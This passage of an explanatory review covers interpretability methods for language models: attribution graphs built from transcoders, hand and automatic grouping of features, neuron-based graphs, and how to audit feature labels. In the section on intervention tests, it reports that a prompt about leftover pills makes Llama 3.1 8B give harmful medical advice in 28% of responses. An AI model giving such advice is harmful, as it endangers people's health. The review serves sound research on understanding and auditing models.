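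The team therefore corrects the copy separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed as an error term, and hold every head's attention pattern and the factors that rescale the model's activations at their original values. The corrected copy gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but only because the corrections force it to. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

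With these values fixed, features influence each other linearly. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* on this prompt and *w*ₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from *s* to *t*, including those through attention heads. The error terms become nodes with arrows going out and none coming in, so a reader can't trace a path back beyond them.

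A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide which nodes to keep, the team scales the arrows into each node so that their absolute strengths add up to 1, puts them in a matrix *M*, and computes

*B* = *M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. *M*² covers paths of two steps, *M*³ paths of three, and so on, so *B* gives each node's influence on every other node along all paths. Pruning removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. The team scores what is left by completeness, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, 236 nodes gave a completeness of 0.87, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave 0.70, and 27 nodes gave 0.58.

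In the last step, Ameisen and colleagues group nodes by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They merged these features because only the word's first letter matters here. They tried automatic methods, such as clustering features by direction, but none produced all the groups they needed. The published diagrams also leave out nodes that they found necessary but boring, such as features for "this is a math problem". They didn't measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible.

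### How far to trust the arrows

The arrows predict moderately well what happens in the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues deleted one feature and measured the effect on another, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. They also disturbed both the corrected copy and the original, and found that the results had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Most of their tests of particular mechanisms are coarser. In these, they change a whole group of features at once and choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect.

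A transcoder can also give the right output by the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example from a layer that computes the absolute value of each input. Two units per input do this exactly, since

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on varied inputs found these units. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned a feature that recognises this input and produces the whole answer for it. The original layer contains nothing like that, but one active feature is sparser than three, so training rewards it. Penalising the transcoder for responding differently from the layer to small changes in the input mostly removed the extra feature. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

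Cross-layer transcoders can leave out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model of logical operations, they can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. For a calendar question, a graph with this fault might show "August" and "six months" exciting "February" directly, omitting the intermediate sum, 14. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

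Olah treats the complexity tax on manifolds as a separate and less serious problem, because the many discrete features can still be accurate. This seems right for the arrows between individual features, but if someone merges those features under one label, the label can be false even if every arrow is correct.

#### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information a head copied but not why the head attended to those positions. For example, Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The original graph for this prompt mainly shows that the answer came from information copied from option B, which doesn't explain how the model chose that option.

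Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. A head's attention score compares the current token's activation with an earlier token's. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*q*ᵢᵀ *W* *k*ⱼ) + remaining terms

Here *a*ᵢ is the activity of a feature on the current token, *b*ⱼ is the activity of a feature on the earlier token, *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are the directions of those features, and *W* combines the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms come from biases and reconstruction errors. For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer.

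Gurnee's team found a boundary head through a pair of count and width features, and that pair is one term in such a sum. The terms for most other counts and widths are zero on that prompt, so even the extended graph doesn't show the constant offset between the two curves.

The method also doesn't automatically find the reasons an attention head ignored other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues couldn't work out how the model computes its "correct answer" features because error nodes obscured the inputs.

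#### Boxes that change from prompt to prompt

A group can have the same label on two prompts and contain different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, although one would expect such a feature if "say 'during'" were a single feature. Larger dictionaries made the features more specialised, so a better dictionary can make groups harder to compare across prompts. Differences in group membership are expected on a manifold, because a feature that covers one stretch should be inactive on the others.

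### Three ways to automate the grouping

Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one or two hours, so several teams have automated the work. Their methods group features based on different kinds of evidence.

#### Responses to extra prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by how they respond to a few variations on the original prompt. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature of the model Gemma 2 2B peaks on "is", so it might just detect that word. On the variations, it also peaks on "the" and "as" before the word "capital", so the method labels it "Say (capital)". The method uses fixed thresholds to assign each feature one of four roles (detecting a word, representing a concept, expressing a relation or promoting a coming word), then groups features with the same role and name.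 Anyone can look up which threshold decided a feature's role, but Birardi and Paulo didn't test how much the groups depend on the exact thresholds.

They checked the groups by swapping them. For example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota, then looked for Saint Paul in the answer. As a control, they used the same number of random features from the same layers.

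| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups succeed | Random features succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Each success rate counts the best result over seven combinations of groups and a range of strengths. This inflates the absolute rates, but the random features were scored the same way, so the difference is convincing. In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new one. Finding that deleting a group only spoils the answer is therefore poor evidence for the group's label.

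The comparison with human work is limited because a human had annotated only the Dallas graph. Birardi and Paulo therefore used Austin as the new answer for each of the other 49 states. The intervention succeeded for 40 states with their own groups and for 38 with the human groups. But both conditions used the automatic method to choose which features to suppress, because no human had grouped the features for those states.

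#### Similar causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons instead of transcoder features. They give each neuron two lists for every prompt. One records how much each input token contributed to its activity, and the other how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely output. If *p* is the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists and *q* that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero, the similarity of the neurons is the harmonic mean

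2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

averaged over the prompts on which both appear. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into as many groups as the researcher asks for.

The harmonic mean is zero whenever *q* is zero, so the method almost never merges neurons with opposite effects. This is meant to keep the groups useful for steering, since opposite effects would partly cancel. On questions about state capitals, with 64 groups, 0.0% of the pairs within a group had completely opposed effects, compared with 10.3% for a common clustering method. However, the groups aren't very distinct, scoring 0.19 on a measure of cohesion that runs from −1 to 1.

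#### Similar descriptions

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses the simplest method. A language model describes each transcoder feature of Gemma 2 2B from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into named groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

They compared the result with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick the group's member out of ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. In another, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group, and it scored 82% for both kinds of group. The second test is the fairer comparison because the automatic method sorts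 features by their descriptions, which gives it an advantage when the test also matches descriptions.

They also ran the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, which require the model to identify a state or country before naming its capital. The method found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying it raised the probability. Such groups are easy to recognise because the place has a name. The method uses only the features' descriptions and ignores their layers, their positions and the arrows between them. The features at opposite ends of Llama's temperature curve, which have labels about cold weather and extreme heat, would therefore be a harder test.

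### Whether neurons make better nodes

Arora and colleagues found that neurons make as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder. A graph of neurons would also avoid one source of error, because neurons are part of the network itself and a researcher doesn't have to check whether a trained substitute learned a different mechanism. Attention still needs separate treatment, and neurons are useful only if readers can understand them.

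In an October 2026 essay, quoted in part by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog thezvi, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He argues that neurons seem to mix meanings mainly because they branch out from one meaning to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

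Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar re-examination of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of its neurons in 2023 and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 sampled neurons. Both the tools and the standard for an acceptable explanation changed in between, so the increase doesn't reflect a change in the neurons.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times. This objection applies to attribution graphs, where a node labelled "iy" would be baffling on a prompt that contains only "do it yourself",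 and one labelled "do it yourself" would mislead on most other prompts.

Transcoder features have done better than neurons in the direct comparisons so far. Ameisen and colleagues found them better on all their measures of interpretability and graph quality. On the capital questions, Patel and colleagues could place 60% of transcoder features in a group but only 22% of neurons. Some neuron graphs had no group for the intermediate state. Part of the difference in percentages comes from the set-up, since they kept about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 transcoder features. They kept more neurons so that the groups would be similar in size, but this also brought in more neurons with little influence. Patel and colleagues also based their descriptions on texts that activate each neuron, and Arora and colleagues found that the nearby words often don't explain why a neuron beyond the first few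 layers is active.

This debate leaves open how to group the nodes that represent a manifold. A neuron that responds only to counts near 40 has one clear function and would pass Cammarata's test, but it covers only part of a longer curve. Perfectly understandable neurons would make the members of a family easier to label, but someone would still have to find the family and decide whether to merge it.

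### Room left, or no room left

Researchers commonly avoid merging features with opposite effects. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. Patel and colleagues instruct their language model never to merge "suppress X" with "X". For a manifold, this rule can separate features that together represent one quantity.

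In a constructed example, two features track how many characters remain on a line, and the next word needs about ten. As the number remaining rises from 5 to 15, "room left" becomes more active and "no room left" becomes less active. Each unit of activation in "no room left" adds 4 to the model's score for a newline, and each unit in "room left" subtracts 4.

| Characters remaining | "Room left" | "No room left" | Total activity | Effect on newline score |
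|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +4 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | +1.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | −1.6 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

ADAG would keep these features apart. Both depend on the same earlier tokens, so *p* could be close to 1, but their effects are opposite, so *q* and their similarity are both 0. ADAG would also give narrower features a similarity of 0 if they never appeared on the same prompt, whatever their effects. With more features along the curve, ADAG might still group neighbours that have the same effect, but it would split the family at ten characters, where the model changes its decision.

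The Ising method could group these features, since it doesn't distinguish features that fire together from features that exclude each other. But merging them under the label "characters remaining" and summing their activities, as one might for any other box, destroys the information about how many characters remain, because the total is 1 in every row. Doubling every activity in the group makes a newline more likely with 8 characters remaining and less likely with 12, so an experimenter who tried it on both prompts might conclude that the group has no consistent role.

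Each rule suits a different purpose. Someone who wants a switch that encourages newlines should keep the features apart. Someone who wants to know which quantity the model uses should merge them, provided that the node records the coordinate. Here the coordinate is

*r* = 5 + 10 × (activity of "room left") / (total activity)

for values between 5 and 15. With activities of 0.3 and 0.7, this gives 8. The arrow from the node to the newline should then have a function attached instead of a single number. In this example, the effect is 8 − 0.8*r*, which implies +0.8 for 9 characters remaining, a value that doesn't appear in the table. In Haiku, the effect would also depend on the length of the next word, so the function would need two inputs.

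As with the clock's hours, moving from 8 characters to 12 requires changing both activities, so the merged node must include its members' tuning curves as well as the current value of *r*.

### Agreeing with a label and catching a wrong one

Most scores for automatic labels measure whether the label fits the examples, but labels can score well without explaining the model's computation. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts. On a sample of 20 of the graphs, a language model picked the right member of a group 87% of the time, about as often as on the other tasks. Although the groups were coherent, only 12 of the 1,885 in the full set had names that referred to any step of arithmetic. Most had names like "plus sign" or "digit tokens", so a reader would learn almost nothing from them about how the model adds.

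A label can also fit the examples and be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues admit that they took a feature to represent any sum ending in 5, when it represents "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". A number ending in 5 did follow in the example texts, so both labels fit. A random sample of sums would also have been a weak test. If the order of the digits matters, the feature should be active for 1 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits under the correct label and for 10 under the wrong one, so the two labels differ on only 9 pairs. To expose the error, a checker has to test a sum such as 37 + 58, which ends in 5 although neither number ends in 6 or 9. The team's plots over all 10,000 sums include every such case.

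#### Labels that fail when someone intervenes

The ADAG study gives a more practical example, in which a prompt about leftover pills makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice in 28% of responses. The researchers measured how strongly each group of neurons contributed on variants of the prompt, then silenced each group on the original prompt.

| Label | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful advice when silenced |
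|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | 88% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | +0.71 | 12% |
| "medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | +0.24 | 56% |

The first two groups behaved as expected from their correlations. But silencing two others had the opposite effect of what we would expect from both their labels and their correlations. Silencing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice instead of increasing it, and silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled harmful advice instead of reducing it. The labels might still describe when these neurons are active, but using them to choose which neurons to silence could have made the model more dangerous.

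#### What people have tested

These studies involve few human judges, and none measures whether readers can catch a mistake. For ADAG, one expert and a language model described the same eight hand-made groups. Another language model then tried to predict the neurons' measurements from each description. Its predictions of the inputs correlated with the true values at an average of 0.78 using the expert's descriptions and 0.77 using the model's. For the effects on outputs, the scores were 0.65 and 0.81. The model that wrote descriptions had an advantage because only the best of its 20 attempts counted. Since a language model also did the scoring, the result doesn't show which descriptions would help a person.

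Patel and colleagues compared their groups with existing human annotations, again using language models as judges. None of these studies compared how well people perform when given a tuning curve, a rule, a plot or a labelled group for the same computation. A useful experiment would plant errors in some of the descriptions, since asking whether a description seems right would measure only agreement. It would record how many errors each reader finds, how many correct descriptions they reject, and how long they take.

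#### What an auditor could do

An auditor with access to the model could still test each kind of description, but would need different material for each.

| Description | Material the auditor needs | A test it could fail | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | The features, and texts with known values | Plot each feature on new texts and look for gaps or extra peaks | The model may not use these features |
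| Stated rule | The coordinate, and where the model applies the rule | Copy an intermediate value, such as 14, into another prompt | The subspace may affect the output only when someone intervenes |
| Plot | The axes, and the share of variance they cover | Leave some values out, then see whether they fall in the right places | Later layers may ignore the shape |
| Labelled group | The members, their activities and the rule for merging them | Predict the direction of an effect on prompts chosen to separate rival labels, with matched random features as a control | The label may hide differences between members |

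Ameisen and colleagues point out that they made mistakes even in addition, where they could eventually check every case, and that distinguishing dozens of shades of refusal must be much harder. There are no true values to plot the refusal features against, so an auditor would have to write pairs of requests on which two plausible labels conflict. Before looking at the activations, the auditor would also have to get other people to judge which request in each pair calls for a firmer refusal.
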